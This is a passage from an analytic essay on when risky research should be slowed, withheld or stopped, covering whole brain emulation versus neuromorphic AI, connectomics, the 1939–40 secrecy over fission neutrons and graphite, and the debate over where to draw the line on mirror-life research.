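People who got emulation first would still face a second dangerous transition, because AI built from scratch would eventually be more powerful than any copied brain. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists reasons why that transition might be easier. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, and perhaps smarter than ordinary people, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over those trying to control it. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition,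 but that its effect on the total risk of both is unclear. He thinks the case for promoting emulation is stronger for someone who doubts that ordinary humans can solve the control problem.

Speeding up a step that only emulation needs may avoid the coupling. Eth (2017) uses dependency diagrams to look for such a step in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Neuromorphic AI and emulation both need neuroscience and computing hardware, but Eth argues that emulation also needs nanoscale neural probes, devices that could record what happens inside the cells of a living brain. Neuromorphic AI could probably do without them, since its designers can replace whatever they don't understand with their own algorithms.

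Probes would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with AI built from scratch. Eth accepts this, but expects emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive close together, with a longer gap between them and AI built from scratch. Gaining two years is therefore more likely to change whether emulation arrives before neuromorphic AI than whether neuromorphic AI arrives before AI built from scratch. But the argument depends on emulation needing the probes. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed in 2008 that slicing preserved brains and experimenting on neurons in the laboratory would be enough, and if they are right, probes are only one of several routes.

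### The case that partial success is harmful

Some critics think emulation research does harm by default. They accept that an accurate emulation of a decent person might protect humanity from misaligned AI. But they think that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would make things worse, and that a programme that makes any real progress will most likely end up in that range.

A brain emulation has to reproduce many types of cell and many circuits, as well as changes that take anywhere from milliseconds to days. The critics argue that researchers will learn to imitate some of this long before the rest. They call the results partial brain emulations, and would count even an accurate long-running simulation of a single neuron as one. AI developers need only the parts that make a system more capable, and they are good at fitting such parts into systems they already have.

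Safety, on the other hand, requires nearly all the parts of the brain. A digital mind that learned like a human but lacked some circuit behind compassion might be very capable but not at all humane. Eth describes a similar relationship as a J-shaped curve, in which an AI somewhat like a brain is messier and harder to align than one built from scratch, and only a very close copy is safer than either.

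The critics consider ways to avoid the danger of a half-finished emulation. Researchers could use machine learning to train the missing parts until the whole brain model performs well. The critics object that a part that works is much easier to find than the one humans have, so each trained part makes the model more capable and less human. Researchers could also copy only the brain's fast electrical activity and ignore the slower chemical changes behind learning. That would avoid giving AI developers the brain's learning algorithm, but the emulation could not form lasting memories. The critics guess that an emulation of a person that stayed accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a current language model.

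The remaining option is for a project to keep its methods secret, but the critics doubt it could do so for the many years the work would take, with the many specialists it would have to employ. Even if the project never built a partial emulation, its scanning and modelling tools would let others build one.

The history of AI gives this argument little support so far. A 2026 assessment, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, sorts the major advances in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. It finds a strong influence on only two, the original idea of a neural network in 1958 and a design for processing images in 1989. It finds none on the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The critics say this is because neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough to offer AI developers much. If so, the record can't show whether a more successful neuroscience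 would be dangerous.

Some people are already waiting for the results. The company Flourish has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". If Flourish would find that algorithm anyway, an emulation project might not bring neuromorphic AI forward by much. The critics answer that an unusually determined project could still find it sooner. But they concede that if somebody else had already discovered the dangerous algorithms but not yet built a dangerous AI with them, finishing an emulation quickly could be worth trying, because the project would have little left to reveal.

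### Byrnes on mapping the brain's wiring

In the partial-success argument, all research that leads to emulation falls into one category. Steve Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who debated alignment with Nielsen, divides this research by what it reveals. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he defends connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons.

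Byrnes's theory is that the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem produce, among other things, the innate drives behind human social behaviour and the reward signals that the learning regions respond to. If people understand the cortex first, they could build an AI that learns as well as a person without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Byrnes would like them to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, ideally long before the cortex.

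Neuroscience is going in the opposite order. According to Byrnes, nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions, which he also thinks are easier to understand. He expects better wiring maps to help correct this. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, much like a list of a trained AI model's parameters, and gives only indirect clues about how the learning happened. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and researchers have mostly traced only those connected with well-studied diseases, such as the hunger circuits, which matter for obesity. A cheap map of the whole brain would therefore add far more knowledge about drives than about learning.

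Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, make a similar case to policymakers. Existing maps of mammalian brains cover fragments of cortex of about a cubic millimetre and leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. They think those structures could suggest how to design better reward functions for AI.

Byrnes also thinks connectomics makes emulation more realistic. He expects that by the time anybody understands the brain well enough to emulate it, somebody could also build brain-like AI. But if a complete human wiring map already existed, emulation might be possible almost as soon as brain-like AI. With very good secrecy and some luck, there might be a few years in which emulations existed but other brain-like AI did not. Byrnes lists several things that could prevent this, including that memories may depend partly on chemistry that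 a wiring map doesn't record.

Byrnes and the critics disagree less than they seem to. One critic says that Byrnes may be right about connectomics, but suspects that a map good enough to help create a powerful emulation would also help create powerful partial ones. That danger depends on how much the map reveals about learning. A bare wiring map probably reveals little. Emulation also requires knowing how connections change with experience, which is much closer to the learning algorithm itself. A project that only maps the wiring is therefore easier to defend than one that goes on to emulate the brain.

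Byrnes considers only the effects on AI. Bostrom points out that a push for emulation would speed up neuroscience generally, including techniques for manipulating people's minds. A detailed map of the circuits behind human drives seems especially likely to help with such manipulation, so someone who counts other dangers too might be less enthusiastic.

### Hanson on which prerequisite comes last

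The economist Robin Hanson worries about how suddenly emulation will arrive. In *Bad Emulation Advance*, he responds to IBM's announcement that it had simulated a billion neurons with 10 trillion connections, more than a cat's brain has. The simulation took 500 seconds to reproduce five seconds of activity. DARPA, a US military research agency, was also spending at least $40 million on a processor that would imitate a mammal's brain. Hanson thought this was big news, and bad news, because it sped up the wrong prerequisite for emulation.

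Hanson would like computing power to be ready last. Computing improves steadily and many companies sell it, so the first emulations would be expensive and would take over jobs gradually as their costs fell. If scanning came last, the transition might still be fairly gradual, but the first team to scan somebody could fill the economy with billions of copies of that one person. Hanson thinks it would be worst for cell models to come last. A single insight could complete them without warning when scans and cheap computers were already available, and whoever had the insight might suddenly gain enormous economic and military power.

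Suppose scanning will be ready in year 18, computing in year 22 and cell models in year 30. Computing counts as ready once a typical project can afford to run one emulation, and the price of computing then halves every two years.

| Change | Emulation arrives in year | Last prerequisite | Emulations a project can afford at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Cell models | 16 |
| Computing 6 years sooner | 30 | Cell models | 128 |
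| Cell models 10 years sooner | 22 | Computing | 1 |

Faster computing doesn't change the date of emulation, because computing had eight years of slack, but it makes the transition much more abrupt, since a project can start with 128 emulations instead of 16. Research may therefore increase the risk even if it doesn't bring emulation sooner. Faster progress on cell models brings emulation forward by eight years but makes the transition more gradual. If each lost year of preparation adds 0.4 percentage points of risk, as in the earlier example, those eight years add 3.2 points. Working on cell models then lowers the overall risk if the more gradual transition reduces it by more than 3.2 points.

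However, this comparison leaves out neuromorphic AI. Suppose neuromorphic AI needs only the cell models and one more year of engineering. If nothing changes, it arrives in year 31, a year after emulation. If the cell models are ready ten years sooner, it arrives in year 21, a year before emulation. In that case, the work Hanson would welcome causes the more dangerous technology to arrive first. A commenter on *Bad Emulation Advance* asked why anyone would scan a brain if they could run a good enough model of how brains work and start with a baby AI.

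Hanson and Byrnes therefore want the research done in nearly opposite orders. Byrnes wants the wiring map early and an understanding of learning late, which is roughly the order Hanson thinks most likely to end in a sudden transition. Hanson's order is better if emulation will arrive before any other powerful AI, because a sudden transition is then the main danger. Byrnes's order seems safer if neuromorphic AI is likely to arrive first. The choice between them depends largely on how close emulation is.

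### How close emulation is

Emulation is a long way off. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) summarises the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, which Schons led. Scientists have completely mapped the wiring of only eleven brains, nine from worms and two from fruit flies. They have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, since 1986, but digital worms still do few things, often inaccurately. Fruit fly models have done better, and one with more than 127,000 neurons correctly reproduced known circuits for feeding and grooming.

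Larger brains are much harder to map. Nobody has mapped more than about a cubic millimetre of a rodent's brain. Mapping costs about $100 per neuron in small animals and over $1,000 in mice, and at $1,000 per neuron a human brain would cost $86 trillion. Most of the cost is paying people to correct the software's tracing errors. AI is learning to do this work, so the price could fall very quickly.

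Researchers need to record living brains to work out how the cells behave, and this may be the harder problem. They can record about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish at once, but only 2% in a mouse and almost none in a human. Schons thinks robust recording of a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. Computing is further along. Researchers have run a basic model the size of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI, although 120 times slower than real time.

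So cell models seem likely to come last, which is the order Hanson likes least. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains what they lack. Scientists understand reasonably well how neurons pass signals over milliseconds, but not how the connections between neurons change over hours and days. The best microscopy destroys the tissue, so nobody can watch the same connections change at that level of detail, and most existing models leave these changes out. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble a person on long-term medication, and one with worse rules might resemble someone drunk or insane. This supports the critics' claim that an emulation has to be nearly complete before anyone can trust it.

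The transition might still be gradual, because emulations would be expensive to run. The assessment estimates that each one would need about 20,000 top-end AI chips, cost $40,000 an hour, and think at most about five times as fast as a person. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else. In Hanson's terms, there may be enough computing for the first emulation long before there is enough for a large workforce.

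### What this does to the arguments

The assessment's author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and thinks it very unlikely that anybody will have scanned a human brain by then. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow and took over the research, the author thinks emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year. Lab-grown neurons need months to mature, for example, and researchers would have to test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain. By then, AI would do almost any mental work far more cheaply than an emulation.

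This removes most of the benefit of emulation research. The author thinks emulations could reduce the risk from AI only if governments stopped AI development for long enough to finish them, and if copies of trusted people then turned out to be useful. The author puts the chance of this at about 1%. Spending $100 million on emulation now would bring it forward by roughly nine days and lower the risk of existential catastrophe by about 0.0003 percentage points.

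If companies reach AGI by scaling up today's methods, most of the harm disappears too, because neuromorphic AI arrives too late to matter, however much emulation research speeds it up. The author estimates that the same $100 million would bring AGI forward by only about a day and calls that negligible, but the benefit is negligible too. At 0.3 percentage points of added risk per year of advance, the net figure from the earlier invented example, one day adds about 0.0008 points, more than twice the risk the spending removes. The author therefore can't ignore the lost day and still count the benefit, though the comparison doesn't show that emulation research is harmful on balance, since the 0.3 is invented.

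The averages also hide an unlikely but far more important case, in which deep learning stalls and the missing idea comes from neuroscience. The critics' argument would then apply in full, because a partial emulation could supply that idea. The author thinks a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that speeds up AI by five years is a generous estimate.

Byrnes's argument also depends on timing. In 2023 he expected language models and their successors to stop improving before they could transform the world, leaving time for brain-like AI to matter, but they have kept improving. He also hoped for complete wiring maps of a primate brain in the 2020s and a human brain in the 2030s, which a researcher who works on such maps called too optimistic. If AGI comes from language models within a few years, the maps will probably be too late to influence it. Connectomics would then do little good, but it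 would also do little to bring AGI forward, so the case that it isn't harmful is stronger than the case that it is valuable.

A long worldwide halt to AI development would make both sides' arguments stronger. Researchers might finish emulation in time to help, and they would have time to map the hypothalamus and brainstem. But developers who could no longer train larger models would have more reason to look for better algorithms in the brain, and any partial emulation would be more valuable to them than it is now.

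## Fission and mirror life: where scientists drew the line

The dispute about emulation is still mostly about plans. Scientists in two other fields have had to decide which of their experiments to abandon or keep quiet about because of where the results might lead. Physicists did this in 1939 and 1940, when they feared a German atomic bomb. Biologists have been doing it since 2024 over mirror life, which nobody is known to be trying to build.

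### Counting neutrons in 1939

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a chain reaction depended on how many new neutrons each splitting atom released. If it released more than one, those neutrons could go on to split further atoms. Counting them would show whether a weapon was worth attempting, although it would not build one.

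In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris could also test whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and suggested that physicists might agree not to publish. He had trouble convincing his own colleagues. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility and, when pressed, put the chance at about 10%. As Szilard remembered it, Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it. In March, Szilard's and Fermi's teams both found that fission releases neutrons. They sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication.

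Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had already sent their first result to *Nature*, which printed it on 18 March. At the end of the month an ally of Szilard's cabled Paris asking them to hold back the rest. The French replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported related work from a laboratory in Washington. Szilard had also promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything, and no cable had come. The group wanted credit for its discovery, and Joliot-Curie believed in open science. On 22 April *Nature* published their estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The modern figure is about 2.5, but both numbers are well above one. By then the New York teams had given up waiting and published too.

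Within days, two groups of German physicists had separately told their government about the military potential of uranium, and officials held a first meeting on 29 April. Historians usually partly credit the French papers, but one of the German letters has the same date as the second paper, so the March paper and the general excitement about fission must have helped prompt the Germans. Silence would have slowed both sides, because the French results also spurred on the British, and the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt that August cites Joliot-Curie's work.

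Withholding the measurement probably wouldn't have slowed them for long. Three teams had made it within weeks of each other, so each team's work was highly replaceable. One laboratory's refusal was also enough to end the agreement.

### Graphite in 1940

The second attempt at secrecy worked better. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Heavy water does this but was rare and expensive. Graphite was cheap, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons. In spring 1940 Fermi's team found that it absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. By Szilard's account, Fermi thought this was absurd and lost his temper. But their senior colleague George Pegram sided with Szilard, and the result stayed secret. Szilard also held back a long paper of his own on uranium and graphite.

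Other physicists were coming to accept secrecy. The French had deposited their latest work in a sealed envelope in October 1939, after war broke out. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley announced the discovery of element 93, which alarmed the British, and that summer American journals began sending papers on uranium to a committee that could delay them. One of the papers that physicists held back, published only in 1946, contained an argument that the common form of uranium could be turned into a new nuclear fuel.

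In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite and reported in early 1941 that it absorbed too many neutrons. His sample was probably impure. The German project relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which saboteurs and bombers attacked in 1943. The project never got a reactor running.

The secrecy, Bothe's error and the reliance on heavy water are all well documented, but they don't show that Fermi's silence kept Hitler from getting the bomb, as a popular story claims. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities could explain Bothe's result and told the Army. The historian Mark Walker argues that the Army chose heavy water because sufficiently pure graphite would have cost too much. In early 1942 the Army also decided that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project. The United States went on to spend about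 $2 billion on its own bomb project.

The secrecy probably did have a smaller effect. Graphite and heavy water were alternative routes to a reactor, and Fermi's number would have been strong evidence that graphite was worth paying for. Without it, the Germans stayed with heavy water, a route the Allies could attack. Even with a working reactor, they would still have been a long way from a bomb.

Secrecy can also give information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

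### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror organism would have the opposite form of each. None exists yet, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop one in 10 to 30 years.

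A letter in *Science* had already warned in 1992, after chemists made the first mirror-image protein, that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life", as Smith (2025) reminded a workshop in *Opening remarks*. Few people took this seriously while mirror life seemed remote. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a 2019 meeting of about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists who recommended that the US National Science Foundation fund work towards mirror bacteria. John Glass, who attended, recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there. Neither chemists nor biologists knew how far the other group had got, the chemists in making large mirror molecules and the biologists in building ordinary cells from scratch.

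People outside the field made the connection. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whose team retrained an AI model to show how easily its safeguards could be removed, began studying the risk with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation interested in catastrophic risks. In 2022 he took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who couldn't reassure him either. When they explained the problem to Glass, he began to feel ill. He had worked on ordinary, non-mirror synthetic cells, and he realised that 20 years of that work "could be setting the world up for this incredible catastrophe".

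*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) set out the case in *Science* in December 2024, alongside a 299-page technical report. The article's 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Think Global Health. Some had been leaders in the field they were now trying to close. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that they included recipients of a $3 million grant from 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

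Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria would probably escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might not be able to attack them either. In the worst case, the bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Adamala and colleagues say that most of them were sceptical at first and that their analysis is uncertain. They considered engineering the bacteria so that they couldn't live outside a laboratory, but concluded that someone could remove such safeguards fairly easily once the organism existed.

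Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that:

- nobody be permitted to do research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria, and funders say publicly that they won't support it
- governments and others take steps to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome, or a full set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell
- regulators consider monitoring purchases of the chemical components of mirror DNA and RNA.

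The scientists wanted no new restrictions on making mirror proteins, DNA and RNA for other purposes, such as drugs that last longer in the body. They also wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue, since much of it doesn't directly help anyone make a mirror bacterium. They thought research on detection and on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules could go ahead, as long as it didn't produce the bacteria or any key precursor.

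The article doesn't specify how far a laboratory may go between making a single mirror protein, which is acceptable, and making a complete set, which is not. Most of the argument since then has been about the work in between, especially on ribosomes, the structures in a cell that make proteins.

### The fight over the ribosome

Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria, and two of the five had signed the *Science* article. But they worry that people could read that article as permitting everything up to the last easy step, or as forbidding any work that might someday help make mirror bacteria. They write that "All biochemistry produces precursor knowledge," so the second reading has no natural limit.

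They compare research to a slippery slope and propose barriers where scientists would have to stop and reassess. A good barrier is easy to recognise and marks a difference that people care about. Their model is the line in human gene editing between changes to one patient and changes that the patient's descendants would inherit. That line has held for about 50 years. A line between "serious" and other diseases is much weaker, since people can always argue about what counts as serious.

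For mirror life, Evans and colleagues suggest five possible barriers: an ordinary ribosome built from scratch, a mirror ribosome, a cell wall or membrane around mirror machinery, a mirror cell that can't reproduce, and one that can't reproduce outside the laboratory. They don't choose one, but they say the mirror ribosome "could serve as the prohibited step for now". Stopping earlier would rule out a lot of research on ordinary biology. They think the later barriers come too late, because by then companies and scientists may have invested too much to stop.

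Kate Adamala also favours stopping at the ribosome. She told Ornes that once mirror ribosomes exist, the path to a self-replicating organism would be pretty straightforward.

The most prominent opponent is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) says that a mirror organism is "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His laboratory needed nearly four years to make the longest single mirror protein chain so far. It has been trying to make a highly simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years away. That ribosome would produce only short chains and small proteins, whereas a living cell contains hundreds to thousands of different components, many of them uncharacterised. Nobody can yet build even an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts.

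Zhu also thinks a mirror ribosome would be worth having. Dozens of mirror molecules are already in development as drug candidates for conditions including cancer and infectious diseases, and the ribosome would probably speed up the discovery of more. He also argues that if a danger this distant justifies stopping basic research, the same reasoning would justify restrictions across biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science.

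The last argument is weaker than the others. Few distant dangers involve an organism that might spread through most ecosystems and could not be recalled, so a test that excludes mirror bacteria would still allow most research. Zhu's argument about difficulty is much stronger, but he and Adamala may be talking about different ribosomes. A simplified ribosome that makes small proteins could be a long way from a cell, while one that makes everything a cell needs could be close. Evans and colleagues say it would be "crystal clear" if a scientist had crossed the ribosome line. It would be clear for a complete ribosome but much less so for a partial or simplified one, and at least one laboratory has already made parts. A usable rule would therefore have to define the line by what the ribosome can do.

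Zhu proposes a different checkpoint, the first ordinary self-replicating cell assembled from natural parts. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so he thinks there would still be time to make rules after that. That depends on what happens to mirror research in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone assembles the ordinary cell in year 15 and a mirror cell takes another three years once both the method and the mirror parts exist.

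| Progress on mirror parts | Parts ready | Earliest mirror cell | Time after the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Year 20 | Year 23 | 8 years |
| Fast | Year 12 | Year 18 | 3 years |

The checkpoint gives plenty of warning if the mirror parts are developed late. But Zhu also wants research on those parts to continue, which uses up the time the checkpoint is supposed to provide. He would answer that this research would make better rules possible and might lead to tools that could detect and destroy mirror organisms. His point about detection is fair, but Adamala and colleagues doubt that countermeasures could work across whole ecosystems.

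A reply to Evans and colleagues, published in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for stopping much earlier. The writer, a physical scientist at RAND, points out that barriers that can be crossed after deliberation work only on people who follow rules. Someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe could not do the long and expensive groundwork alone, so "The way to stop them is to not do their work for them." The gap between permitted research and a mirror organism would have to be too wide for such a person ever to cross, even if this meant losing useful science.

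This argument depends on the groundwork being hard to replace. 80,000 Hours cites estimates that getting from today's science to mirror life would take roughly $500 million to $1 billion. That is far too much for a terrorist group, though not for a large government. But according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the geneticist George Church, who signed the *Science* article, thinks a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work. If he is right, the need for groundwork is already less of a barrier.

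Some scientists doubt that mirror life is a serious danger. Sugars called glycans occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms, even in pathogens, and immune systems can recognise both. A mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. The immunologist Timothy Hand was initially unworried because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering the earlier stages of an immune response, when cells first have to detect the invader. Experiments with harmless mirror molecules could settle part of this disagreement, but nobody can test the whole claim safely, because that would require a mirror organism.

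Both sides have interests in the outcome. Zhu's laboratory makes the molecules that restrictions might affect, and he declares competing interests. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, notes that public agencies paid for the early research, while philanthropies linked to concern about existential risk have supported the campaign against it. But several signatories argued against their own research programmes, so self-interest is a poor explanation of their position.

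### What institutions have decided

Institutions agree much more about mirror organisms than about their precursors. At a 2025 meeting to mark 50 years since the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, nobody argued that the potential benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks, according to slides posted by the National Academies. The slides go further than the *Science* article, with a statement that nobody should fund or establish "key enabling technologies" for mirror life either.

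Signatories of the *Science* article set up a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which then helped organise a series of conferences. Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris in June 2025. Many felt that self-regulation was not enough, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, although Adamala said virtually everyone who had wanted to build mirror cells had already agreed not to. Researchers met again in Manchester that September.

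Later the same month, the US National Academies held a two-day workshop in Washington at the fund's request. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the workshop's proceedings, records individual opinions and no consensus. Ellington had doubts about the danger but said a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Another participant thought natural obstacles might stop progress towards a mirror organism, and a third said it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. James Smith, who runs the fund, wanted unambiguous technical milestones at which work would pause while people weighed the evidence.

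The lawyer Alta Charo told the workshop how earlier bans had gone wrong. Some laws of the 1990s against human cloning defined it so badly that they also covered ordinary laboratory work. In 2015 the organisers of a summit on gene editing advised a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus", but didn't say what would count as one. Charo thinks a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a disguised prohibition. So if scientists agree to stop work on the precursors at the ribosome until the risks are clearer, they should also say what evidence would let them continue.

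UNESCO has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, but Charo pointed out when the recommendation was still a draft that it has no means of enforcement. Funders may have more influence for now, because work this expensive can't proceed without them. Ornes reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other major philanthropies have announced they will not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism.

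International bodies have focused their warnings on mirror life rather than mirror molecules. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that mirror molecules are not a focus of concern, though they may carry some risk. It reports that "some scientists" regard the ribosome as a red line, but does not endorse that view. According to the United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board in March 2026 called the risks of the molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the board also warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and let more people attempt it.

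RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* says that national governments have not yet articulated policy responses. A UK Government note suggests one possible rule, a limit on the size of mirror DNA that anyone may make. This would allow the short strands useful in medicine but prevent a complete genome. Such a limit is easy to check, but it would not cover ribosomes. As of early December 2026, there is wide agreement that nobody should make a mirror organism, but not on where the research leading to one should stop.

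### What makes a good stopping point

In both cases, people tend to start with how far a step is from the end point. Distance matters because research far from the end usually leads to many other things as well and leaves more time to change course. But distance can be a poor guide to a step's importance. The neutron count of 1939 was six years and an enormous industrial effort away from a bomb, yet it helped persuade governments to begin. Mirror life is different because scientists already assume it is possible in principle. Building a mirror ribosome would mostly supply a missing part, though it might also convince investors that the rest was achievable.

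The ease of the remaining steps seems to matter most, because it determines whether anybody could still stop later. The *Science* article likewise recommends rules that leave several difficult, expensive and slow steps before anyone could create mirror life. After Fermi's graphite result, building a bomb still required the resources of a large state, but once someone had made a mirror cell that can grow only in the laboratory, the main remaining step would be to remove its safeguards.

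| Stopping point for mirror life | What stopping there would sacrifice | How hard the rest would be |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ribosome built from scratch | A lot of research on ordinary biology | Very hard |
| Mirror ribosome | Faster discovery and production of mirror drugs | Disputed |
| Complete mirror genome or protein set | Little | Probably much easier |
| Mirror machinery inside a membrane | Little | Easier still |
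| Mirror cell with safeguards | Little | Fairly easy |

The second column covers other uses, judged by what people would actually lose without the research. Adamala and colleagues say that useful mirror molecules can be made without mirror bacteria, which is a good reason to give up the bacteria but a weaker reason to give up the ribosome. The UK note says that synthetic chemistry can't currently produce some promising mirror components at scale, and a ribosome might. Stopping before the ribosome could therefore deprive some patients of a drug or make them wait years for one.

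A laboratory can destroy a mirror ribosome, which cannot reproduce by itself, but nobody could recall a mirror bacterium that had spread. Knowledge is almost as hard to take back. Joliot-Curie's group kept its later work secret, but German physicists had already read its earlier papers. A pause, by contrast, is usually reversible. Fermi's graphite result could still be published after the war, and if experiments show that immune systems can handle mirror bacteria, scientists can resume work on mirror ribosomes after losing a few years.

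On these criteria, a mirror ribosome that can make most of a cell's proteins looks like the best place to draw the line for now. A line there would not restrict current drug research, and it comes before the steps that would be hardest to control. This assumes Adamala is at least roughly right about how easy the remaining steps would be, and Zhu knows as much as anyone about how hard ribosomes are to make. But if he is right, his laboratory is still years from making even a simplified mirror ribosome, so the line would barely restrict his work in the meantime.

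## Choosing what to do with the verdict

Biologists who work on mirror ribosomes have a published recommendation to follow or dispute, but most researchers who conclude that their project would raise the risk of catastrophe have no such guidance. They can continue, postpone the work, keep the result private, release it under conditions, switch to protective work, or try to agree on a rule with everyone else who could do the same research.

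### What each choice gains and costs

Carrying on is reasonable if the project would hardly change when powerful AI arrives, or if it removes more danger than it adds. It also keeps a careful person in the field. A commenter on Soares's model of serial time guessed that if the 20% of capabilities researchers most worried about alignment all gave up capabilities work, AI would slow by only 5% to 10%, partly because computing power drives half of the progress. The researchers who stayed would be those who took the danger least seriously, with no worried colleagues to persuade them later. Still, if powerful AI was ten years away, the departures would delay it by six months to a year. One researcher leaving alone would cause almost none of that delay, but would also remove only one careful person from the field.

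Postponing a project helps only if somebody is waiting for it or soon will be. In the running example, the reliability method has three years of slack, so finishing it two years late would not delay X or give anyone more time to prepare. Meanwhile, people who use weaker agents would go without it for two years. If the method is critical, a delay helps much more, especially when a treaty or a set of safety tests is nearly ready. Researchers can also change the order of their work. Byrnes, for example, wants people to map the circuits behind human drives before they understand how the cortex learns.

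Keeping a result private has the advantage that a researcher can decide to do it after getting the result. Two people in the discussion of Soares's model advised students who were afraid of discovering something dangerous not to publish it if they did. Fermi's team kept its graphite measurement private. Researchers can also withhold only the dangerous part. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a safety method that uses a deliberately unsafe model component, but does not release the component.

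The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't find mistakes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, compares a safety claim that nobody outside can test to a scientific result whose authors withhold their code. The survey also cites Shevlane and Dafoe, who argued in 2020 that whether publication helps attackers or defenders depends on the field. They warned AI researchers against simply copying the customs of computer security, where publishing a flaw often gets it fixed.

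A researcher who controls a model or a tool can release it with a safeguard. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, tells authors to do this for models with a high risk of misuse, for example by making users accept a code of conduct. A code of conduct won't stop somebody who intends harm, and safeguards like this don't work for an idea that anyone can reuse after reading the paper. A safeguard works better when the researcher can refuse access, though that also shuts out some people with good uses for the tool.

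Switching to protective work is attractive if defences are likely to come too late. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automated research could produce offensive capabilities before the defences against them. Safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, and institutions may not speed up at all. Nielsen's test also supports switching, because it favours building capacity outside the AI companies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, look for measures that reduce both the risk of AI taking over and the risk of people misusing it. They think many alignment techniques reduce the first risk but increase the second, while slowing the race between developers or requiring outside risk assessments before release would probably reduce both. But an excellent machine learning researcher may be mediocre at drafting regulations, and switching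 wastes years of training.

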